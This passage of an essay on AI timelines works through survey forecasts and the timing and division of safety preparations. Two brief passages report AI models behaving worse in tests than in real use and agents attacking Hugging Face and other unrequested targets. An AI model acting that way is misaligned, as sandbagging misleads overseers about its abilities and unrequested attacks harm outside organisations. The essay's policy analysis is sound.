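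The pooled 2023 HLMI forecast is almost flat, at 2.6% to 2.9% a year until 2047, and then falls to just under 1.5% a year. At those rates, a loss of more than about 38 times the yearly cost justifies being ready immediately (1 / 0.026), and a loss of less than about 34 times the yearly cost never justifies being ready (1 / 0.029). Between these values the formula gives 2027, but only because of a small rise in the forecast that could be a rounding error.

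In individual researchers' forecasts, the yearly chance usually rises, so they can be used to set a date. If the safeguard must be ready once the chance passes 3% a year, the median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing give a date around 2028, about five years after the survey, when the average rate rises from 2.1% to 3.8%. The early answers start at 5.1%, so the safeguard would be needed at once, while the late ones don't pass 3% until about 2073. Averaging such forecasts produces the flat curve, which can't be used to set a date.

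Many dangers have both kinds of cost. The two rules then combine into

a = h × L + b × F / (1 − F)

This approach gives a date even when the yearly chance of arrival is flat, because the cumulative probability, F, keeps rising. Suppose each year of being late costs nine times as much as each year of being early, and being late at all adds a fixed loss worth ten years of upkeep. The target probability on the 2023 curve then falls from 10% to about 7.6%, which moves the planning date roughly a year earlier.

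### Arguments for acting on a 10% chance

Well before the recent surveys, several people argued that society should prepare for AI even if it was probably decades away. The best-known version is Stuart Russell's comparison with aliens. In a 2014 newspaper article, Russell, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that people were treating AI more or less that way. In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice and receive an automatic out-of-office reply.

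Russell's underlying point in the book is that the right time to start worrying about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, governments would not wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

This is a good argument against waiting for the median date, but it doesn't show that a 10% chance is enough to justify preparing, because the aliens and the asteroid are certain to arrive. To match the 2023 survey, the message would have to give a 10% chance of arrival within four years. Most people would presumably still want some preparation, but how much would depend on how expensive it was.

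In 2016 Holden Karnofsky argued that a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years was enough to make it a priority for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he led, which later helped pay for the 2023 survey. He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He held the estimate of at least 10% with what he called moderate robustness, and a lower figure of 1% with high robustness. The foundation chooses causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are, and Karnofsky based his case on the importance of transformative AI and how few people were working on it.

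He returned to the question in a 2021 blog essay on AI timelines. Here he defined transformative AI as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. By then he put the chance of it arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He acknowledged that no mature field of AI forecasting existed and argued that people should act on the best available estimates until one did. He mostly asked for vigilance and for actions that would be good in any case, rather than a rush to do something.

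Three of the sources behind Karnofsky's essay gave figures for 2036. The 2016 ESPAI implied about 20%, Ajeya Cotra's estimate based on the computing power of the human brain gave 18%, and an analysis based on the record of other ambitious research goals gave 8%. These figures are less independent than they look, because six of the nine analyses the essay summarised came from Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky disclosed.

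The forecasts in the newer surveys exceed his thresholds. A 10% chance over twenty years is about 0.5% a year, whereas the pooled 2023 HLMI forecast starts at 2.6% a year and reaches about 44% after twenty years, and the FAOL forecast reaches about 14%. Anyone who accepted the 2016 argument and treats these milestones as roughly comparable should find the case for preparation stronger now, whichever forecast they use. But the argument was about whether to start work on a problem, not when any particular safeguard had to be finished.

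### How large is the loss?

The ESPAI has also asked how likely AI is to end in disaster, which is one ingredient of L. The general version of the question asks for the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% in the 2023 round (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), and the median was 10% and the mean 18.3% in the 2024 round (Portfolio).

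The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small group moves from 5% to the next common answer, 10%. Opinion on the risk probably shifted less than the median suggests. Portfolio also gives combined results for three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of them in 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

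An expected loss should be calculated from the mean, since it has to include the people who give high probabilities. But the mean depends on how the question is worded. Another 2023 question asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the "extremely bad" option, which used extinction as its example. That mean is little more than half the mean from the direct question. A planner who uses 9% instead of 16.2% or 18.3% gets a much smaller L.

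Who answers also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard, asked a similar question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5%. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are hardly typical. By contrast, Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

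L includes only the part of the risk that a safeguard would remove, which the survey didn't measure, so none of these figures is L itself. Suppose that the 18.3% applies to an HLMI that arrives without a safeguard, and that the safeguard would remove a tenth of that risk. At 2.6% a year, each year without the safeguard then adds a risk of 0.026 × 0.183 × 0.1, or about one in 2,100, of extinction or something similarly bad. With the 9% figure, the added risk is about one in 4,300. Both risks are small in a single year but large compared with those that governments normally accept for whole populations.

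The same calculation applies to harms short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts that IDM described, counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, its experts put dangerous AI capabilities, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power above 10% even with safeguards. If a safeguard cut the five-year chance of a $100 billion loss from 12% to 7%, it would save an expected $5 billion, so it would be worth up to $1 billion a year over those five years.

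A 10% chance of extinction is easy to confuse with a 10% date. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. His figure combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives in time with the chance that it then kills everyone. The pooled HLMI forecast gives about a 25% chance of arrival in any ten years before 2047. If only HLMI could cause extinction, someone who accepted that forecast would have to put the chance of extinction after arrival at 40% or more to reach Hubinger's figure. He may well expect AI much sooner than the survey respondents do.

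### Are the numbers too soft to multiply?

Every input here is a rough judgement. Portfolio relays a warning from the survey's organisers that nobody knows how accurate expert opinion is on an unprecedented risk. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* criticises the 2023 answers as inconsistent. He argues that if HLMI can do everything better than people, AI should already count as vastly better than humans, so a 10% chance of this two years later makes no sense. He also thinks the respondents' probabilities for what AI will be able to do by 2043 contradict one another.

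The estimates also vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle 90% of non-zero estimates for AI causing extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Cotra thought any probability from about 2% to 45% could be defensible for transformative AI by 2036. Multiplying ranges this wide gives an even wider one.

Wording explains only part of the spread. Critics quoted in Scientific American objected to how the survey framed its extinction question, but AI Impacts replies that it asked about such outcomes in four ways in 2023 and got similar medians. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance still varied from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

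Multiplying averages can also understate the risk if the people who expect AI early also expect it to go badly. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of early arrival and a 30% chance of disaster if it happens, while another gives 2% for both. Multiplying the two averages (11% and 16%) gives a risk of about 1.8%. Calculating each person's risk before averaging gives 3.0%.

Even rough estimates can settle many decisions. If the estimate that the safeguard is worth up to $1 billion a year could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a programme costing $100 million a year would still be worthwhile, and one costing $10 billion a year would not. A more precise estimate matters only for programmes costing between about $330 million and $3 billion a year. A government that skips this calculation and plans for 2047 is still acting as if being ready a year late were as bad as being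 ready a year early.

But this reply doesn't work for decisions that depend entirely on extinction risk. If the chance of extinction could be one in a million or 37%, a planner can't use the calculation to decide on almost any large programme.

### Wasted money and bad rules

Early action has drawbacks beyond the cost of upkeep. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in April 2026, lists several. Compliance costs can favour large companies over start-ups. Limits on open-source development can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly designed rules can hamper the use of AI for defence. Some of the damage is hard to see because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Scientific American reports a related complaint that attention to distant scenarios draws effort away from discrimination, privacy and labour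 rights, which AI already affects.

These costs belong in a, the yearly cost of being ready early, and including them can move the target date by years. Suppose a rule costs 1 a year to maintain and each year it is late costs 9. The ratio is 9, so the target is the 10% date. If the rule also does 1.25 a year of harm while it isn't needed, a rises to 2.25 and the ratio falls to 4. The target is then the 20% date, which moves it from 2027 to 2031 on the 2023 curve.

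Waiting can also improve the safeguard. The EU's AI Act originally had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so a version passed quickly in 2021 would have missed the systems that soon mattered most. If a year of learning adds v to the safeguard's value, the planner facing a fixed loss should wait until h × L exceeds a + v, not just a. The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical rules, which become outdated quickly and are hard to repeal.

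The case against planning for the 10% date is much weaker for preparations that leave later choices open. A regulator can hire technical staff, build tests for dangerous abilities and draft emergency powers without restricting anyone yet. ESPAI respondents seem to see a similar difference. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 72% wanted more AI safety research, but they split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress over the next five years: 34% would feel most optimistic with faster progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current pace. If AI arrives late, society would lose far more from having slowed progress than from having done safety research early.

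### The cost of false alarms

When a forecaster warns that HLMI could arrive by a 10% date, the date will pass without it nine times out of ten, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster renews the warning with a new 10% date each time, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five dates in a row will pass without HLMI. The public may stop listening long before then, which is close to Valentine's worry about talk of AI doom.

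AI forecasting also has a record of failures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones or from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasts that warn of early arrival may also speed AI up, because they attract money and talent.

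A planner can put a price on lost credibility. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, c the credibility lost if nothing happens, and B the benefit if AI does arrive. With a 10% chance of arrival, acting is worthwhile if

0.1 × B > C + 0.9 × c, or B > 10C + 9c

Planning for the 10% date makes sense only if the benefit is more than ten times the cost of preparing, assuming false alarms don't damage credibility. If each false alarm does as much damage as the preparations cost, the benefit has to be more than nineteen times that cost.

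The size of c depends on what people said. Nobody feels cheated when a year of fire insurance ends without a fire, because the insurer never claimed that a fire was coming. Similarly, a government loses much less when the date passes if it presented its preparations as insurance against a one-in-ten chance than if it announced that human-level AI was imminent. The public statements of September 2026 were closer to announcements of imminent arrival. The L.A. Times quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Although "could" makes this a statement of possibility, many people will remember the deadline.

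### Does the argument prove too much?

If the possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by almost any probability gives a large number. A planner could use this to justify unlimited spending on AI and on any other imaginable catastrophe. RAND's review raises this objection to the common claim that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, which it says would support almost any level of precaution if taken to extremes.

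A 10% chance of arrival isn't small. People routinely insure against far less likely events, and Karnofsky's 2016 threshold excluded only remote possibilities, by requiring a substantial probability before the size of the stakes counted. But for a typical project, the argument does depend on small probabilities, because arrival alone doesn't mean the project will prevent a disaster. If a project has a 10% chance of being needed in time, disaster then has a 10% chance of following, and the project would remove 1% of that risk, its overall chance of preventing a disaster is one in 10,000.

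The first few researchers on a neglected safety problem may remove much more risk than the thousandth, so L should be the loss that the next piece of spending would prevent. L shrinks as the easy work gets done, and spending should stop when a / L rises above the yearly chance of arrival, even if the total danger is still huge. The same test applies to pandemics and nuclear war. The objection remains serious where L is large only because it counts everyone who might live in the distant future. A government that accepts the case for preparation on the basis of a $100 billion loss doesn't need to decide whether to count those people.

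### RAND's advice

RAND's review, written mainly for US policymakers, rejects picking one best date. It advises treating forecasts as a basis for scenarios, "not point estimates to optimize around". Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and RAND wants policymakers to treat early AGI the same way, as something plausible and serious for which few plans exist. The review discloses that language models did most of the drafting, while Gopal Sarma and his three co-authors directed, checked and revised the text.

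The review divides policies into those that make sense whenever AI arrives and those that depend on the date. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of trends, and forums for international coordination. RAND would fund these regardless of the forecasts. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes late arrival. Governments should state such assumptions openly and decide in advance when to review them.

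When to act also depends on the policy area. RAND advises planning security measures for the earlier of the plausible dates and adopting them in response to what AI has been shown to do in tests, before anyone releases it. Under the cost-ratio rule, this implies that preparing too late is many times worse than preparing too early. Support for research and computing infrastructure should be steady, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs and wages are visible, but governments need to set up the retraining programmes and unemployment insurance years earlier.

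RAND also wants forecasts to be more useful to decision-makers. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a given policy would change that chance, so forecasters should give separate probabilities for different policies. And if powerful AI could arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments are too slow. The ESPAI's latest round, for example, was published 21 months after its fieldwork.

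The advice is weakest on triggers. The summary calls for concrete ones, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But a later chapter warns against tripwires that set off automatic responses, since AI has already passed many supposed thresholds without a dramatic change in policy. The two passages are consistent only if a trigger starts a review, which takes time, instead of an immediate action.

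The review also describes the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 as having "limited operational consequence". That may be true of a general strategy, but three years is more than half the time the EU took between proposing the AI Act and enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. A trigger helps only if the response takes less time than the gap between the trigger and the danger. If AI automates half of AI research two years before it becomes dangerous, a government can still deploy defences it has already built, but it can't complete a new five-year programme in time. Slow preparations have to begin based on a forecast, before any trigger is reached.

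## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

A single safeguard has one readiness date, but a government or foundation pays for many projects and can aim them at different arrival dates. Some projects will help only if AI comes within a few years, and others need decades to become useful. The planner therefore has to decide how much effort to put into preparing for each possible date.

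### The allocation rule

Take two scenarios, early arrival with probability p and late arrival with probability 1 − p. The planner has a fixed amount of effort and spends x of it on the early scenario and y on the late one. Returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and a doubling does k times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. The expected benefit is

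p × k × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(y)

At the best split, moving an hour of work from one scenario to the other gains nothing. That happens when p × k / x equals (1 − p) / y, so the share of effort for early arrival is

x / (x + y) = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

The same reasoning works for any number of scenarios, with each one's share of effort proportional to its probability times the effect of work done for it. If early arrival has a 10% chance, late arrival has a 90% chance, and effort counts five times as much in the early scenario, that scenario gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36% of the effort.

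| Effect of early-scenario work, compared with late | Share if early arrival has a 5% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 times | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5 times | 21% | 36% | 56% |
| 9 times | 32% | 50% | 69% |
| 20 times | 51% | 69% | 83% |

Nobody can measure the multiplier precisely, but a rough balance is good enough, because moderate errors do little harm. Nearly ignoring a scenario does much more. If the right share for early arrival is 36%, a planner who gives it half the effort does as well as one who splits the effort correctly but has 4% less of it. Giving early arrival only 10% is like losing 21% of the total effort, and giving it 1% is like losing 63%.

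Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that logarithmic returns are a suitable model for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose a safety problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Increasing the work from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds one third to the chance of solving it. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same amount but takes a hundred times as much extra work.

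He warns that this assumption has a large effect on the results. If benefits grow with the square root of effort instead, returns diminish more slowly and the share for early arrival falls from 36% to 24%. If returns don't diminish at all, every hour should go to late arrival, because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

### Why timing changes the value of work

Some kinds of work are worth more when done early. But in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on a technical safety problem may learn that it was the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway.

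Ord weighs this against several advantages of starting early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, because less effort goes in the wrong direction. A person or organisation that improves its skills early has longer to use them. Early work can also bring in more workers, and he thinks an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later labour. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so ten times as many people can't finish it in a tenth of the time. He is least certain about this last point, since his examples from business suggest a head start of only a couple of years.

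He concluded that people should first build the field and set its direction, and leave most of the direct research for later decades. He thought specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. But he used Müller and Bostrom's median date of 2040, then 26 years away. A planner who focused on their 10% date of 2022 would have had only eight years to build a field and then wait for it to do the research.

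Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took this uncertainty about the date into account. If AI arrives late, many people will have had a chance to work on its risks, probably with more money and public attention. If it arrives soon, only those already working on the risks or about to start can help. Each of them makes more difference, because each additional person contributes less than the one before and there are so few of them.

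This changes how today's workers should apply the allocation rule. Suppose they have 100 units of effort, and later workers will add 400 if AI arrives late. The rule applies to all 500 units, so if early arrival has a 10% chance and effort is equally effective in both scenarios, early arrival should get 50 units. Today's workers have to supply all 50, which is half of their effort. With a multiplier of five, early arrival should get about 179 units, so today's workers should spend all 100 of theirs on it.

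### Putting numbers on the argument

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within twenty years of 2015 and "later" as the fifty years after that. He compared the value of a little extra work on each with

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here S stands for soon and L for later. The first ratio compares their probabilities. The second compares how relevant today's work would be in each case, to account for nearsightedness. The third compares the total resources each problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution. If the result is above 1, extra work on early arrival is worth more than extra work on later arrival.

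He asked colleagues for estimates and took the medians, which were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though late arrival was four to five times as likely. The estimates varied so widely that multiplying the lowest of each gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153.

This model leaves out Ord's point that work can attract more work. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model, in which effort on each problem grows exponentially and a 1% boost today still means 1% more work whenever AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, that boost is equally useful at any date. The comparison then depends on how easily today's workers can add 1%, which depends on how much work people have already done. His colleagues' median estimate was that three times as much work had been done on late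 arrival as on early arrival. Multiplying by the probability ratio gives 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable in this model. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early arrival.

The surveys now support a much higher probability ratio. On the pooled 2023 HLMI forecast, counting from December 2026, the chance of arrival is about 45% within twenty years and 29% in the following fifty, a ratio of about 1.5. On the FAOL forecast, the chances are about 14% and 27%, a ratio of about 0.5. If the other estimates hadn't changed, early work would have the advantage even under the growth model, by a factor of more than four with HLMI and about 1.6 with FAOL. But those estimates came from only five people each and are more than a decade old. The field has grown a great deal since, and if much of the new work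 assumes early arrival, the advantage is smaller.

The amount of later work is also uncertain. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues that funders should probably spend more now, reports that effective altruist funding grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, funding would increase tenfold in a little over seven years. But one of the funders it names, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Planners who leave preparation for late arrival to better-funded successors are therefore relying on money that may not come.

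### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026. By then his median date for AI that transforms the world was 2038, and his central 80% of probability ran from three to a hundred years away. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to defend a narrow range, and that people should plan for all the credible dates instead of siding with those who expect AI soon or those who expect it late.

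Ord describes two mistakes that officials tend to make. One is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until experts agree. He thinks they probably won't agree until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be possible.

A single most likely date also doesn't show how widely the possibilities vary. By Ord's reading, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term was the most likely, but a plan made only for that term would probably have been wrong, because the forecast gave a 65% chance of arrival before or after it.

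The world will also have changed more if AI arrives later. If transformative AI came in 2028, Ord would expect much the same companies, technology and politicians as in 2026. By 2035, the leading companies could have gone bankrupt, China could have built its own advanced chip industry, and high unemployment could have made strict regulation popular. Work aimed at late arrival should therefore depend less on who is in power now or how today's models work. For early arrival, Cotton-Barratt suggests making specific assumptions about the kind of AI that will appear, to solve at least some cases in time.

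In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues similarly present four OECD scenarios for the period up to 2030. In the slowest, progress stalls, as passenger aircraft speeds did after 1960. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can work on its own towards broad goals. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so a planner has to assign them before using the allocation rule.

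Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The researchers make no specific policy recommendations, but they call contingency planning across several scenarios essential.

How far to shift towards early arrival depends on what others are doing. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for it. People who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much, and he suspects that they undervalue projects that need five or more years. If early arrival should get 36% of a group's effort but already gets 60%, the group's next hour is worth about 2.7 times as much on late arrival as on early arrival. A new donor should therefore look at the field's total spending before applying the rule to their own budget.

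### Sorting preparations

Some preparations help whether AI comes early or late. The allocation rule splits effort so that the last hour spent on each scenario is worth the same. So if an hour of general preparation is 70% as useful as specialised work in the early scenario and 60% as useful in the late one, it is worth 1.3 hours of specialised work. General preparations should take priority whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100.

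The lead times below are rough estimates of the time needed to get a first useful result. They vary between countries, and finishing the full job can take much longer.

| Preparation | Lead time | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Months | Useful at once | Useful if people keep practising and updating it |
| Evaluation capacity | Months to two years | Can identify dangerous systems already in use | Tests become outdated, but skilled staff remain useful |
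| Security | One to several years | Protects the first very capable models from theft | Still needed, against stronger attackers |
| Legislation | Two to six years | Often too late unless work has already begun | Useful if regulators can revise it |
| Training researchers | Three to six years | Helps only those already well into training | Very useful, since they can train others |
| Basic research | Five to twenty years | Rarely finished in time | Potentially the most useful of all |

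Incident response and evaluation capacity come first because they are quick to build and useful whether AI arrives early or late. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and had begun working with them by November. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi reports that AI companies have not granted all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets, so providing access may take longer than agreeing to it.

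Legislation is the hardest kind of preparation to assign to either early or late arrival. The EU's experience shows that it can take more than five years, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that politics can keep up. A law also has to remain effective as the technology changes. Bengio and colleagues calculate that, if efficiency improves as fast as current estimates allow, developers could match a given level of AI ability in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power. A rule that covers only models above a fixed amount of computing power could then miss equally dangerous models that use less.

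Training and basic research can be worthwhile even for someone who expects AI soon. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving by then. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that when someone's best project takes five to ten years, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives early.

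### Waiting for a trigger

Governments and companies can also prepare a response now and carry it out only if they observe a specific trigger, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Policy writers call these plans if-then commitments. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents that describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable.

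Triggers let society avoid strict measures that may never be needed, but they leave less time to act. Suppose a new licensing system takes five years to set up, and officials can do the first four years of work before any trigger. Suppose also that the trigger would come at least one year before AI arrives in 60% of cases, and at least five years before in only 10%. Doing the early work first would give officials a 60% chance of being ready in time, compared with 10% if they did nothing until the trigger.

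Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that there may never be a clear warning that human-level AI is close. He described an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Most people who were alone reported it, but people in groups usually saw the others sitting calmly and stayed put. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it at once, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thought human-level AI would have no equivalent, and that after each advance people could still say it was far away.

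A technology can work sooner than even the people building it expect. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but oversaw the first one three years later.

Several findings from 2026 support the objection. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. A dangerous ability could therefore exist before any test reveals it. The threshold may also be unclear. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountain, which looks distinct from below but has no obvious edge to hikers inside it. A plan that begins "when AGI arrives" could fail because officials are still arguing about whether it has arrived.

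In the same year, agents built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives this as one of two reasons for wanting slower progress; the other is AI's growing role in building its successors. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. But in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The evidence persuaded much of the industry but not the government whose help it needed, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

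Triggers work best when people can check whether they have occurred and the response is ready. "An AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems" is a better trigger than "AI becomes dangerous", and suspending that agent's access is a better response than starting to draft a law.

### Can policy move the date?

The cost-ratio rule and the allocation rule both assume planners can only predict the arrival date, but governments and companies could also delay it. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI safer. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments to seek wider agreements that include authoritarian states. He did not want to stop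 training models.

Two extra years lengthen a four-year preparation period by half and a twenty-year one by a tenth. If effort per year stays constant and returns are logarithmic, the benefit is ln(1.5) in the first case and ln(1.1) in the second, so it is more than four times as large when AI is close. The chance of finishing a safeguard too late also falls by a larger proportion when the safeguard takes less time. Under the pooled HLMI forecast, delaying every possible arrival by two years lowers that chance from 13% to about 8% for a safeguard that takes five years, and from 45% to about 41% for one that takes twenty.

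The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is Ord's nearsightedness argument applied to a slowdown, and it implies that a year gained just before a danger appears is worth more than one gained long before. But someone who waits for the ideal moment to slow down may miss it.

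A delay of two years would also require much stronger measures than companies have adopted so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's model, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which is at most about a fifth of two years. Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period, if it continued throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing one large training run by six weeks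 would gain only two or three days.

### The case against slowing

The main objection to a slowdown is that others would catch up. Amodei himself calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips so that the US keeps its lead during a slowdown. This makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

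Zvi thinks this objection is fairly weak because the US lead is large. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown needed, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks two years gained by the US alone would help but leave much of the danger in place.

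Slowing down also delays the benefits. Amodei hopes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay means more deaths that AI could have helped prevent. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk, and his claim that one or two years would reduce it greatly is a judgement, not the result of a model.

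Critics have also argued against slowing down on the grounds that distant dangers distract from present harms. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others raised this objection to a 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. The objection is weaker in 2026 because one of the dangers Amodei wants time to address is attacks that AI agents have already carried out.

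Planners who expect a slowdown should avoid counting it twice. The HLMI forecasts assume no major disruption to science, so they probably leave out most of the delay from a strict slowdown. The FAOL forecasts may already include some of it. For HLMI, if a two-year slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the chance that a five-year safeguard comes too late falls only from 13% to about 12%, so the possibility of a slowdown does not justify starting work on the safeguard later.
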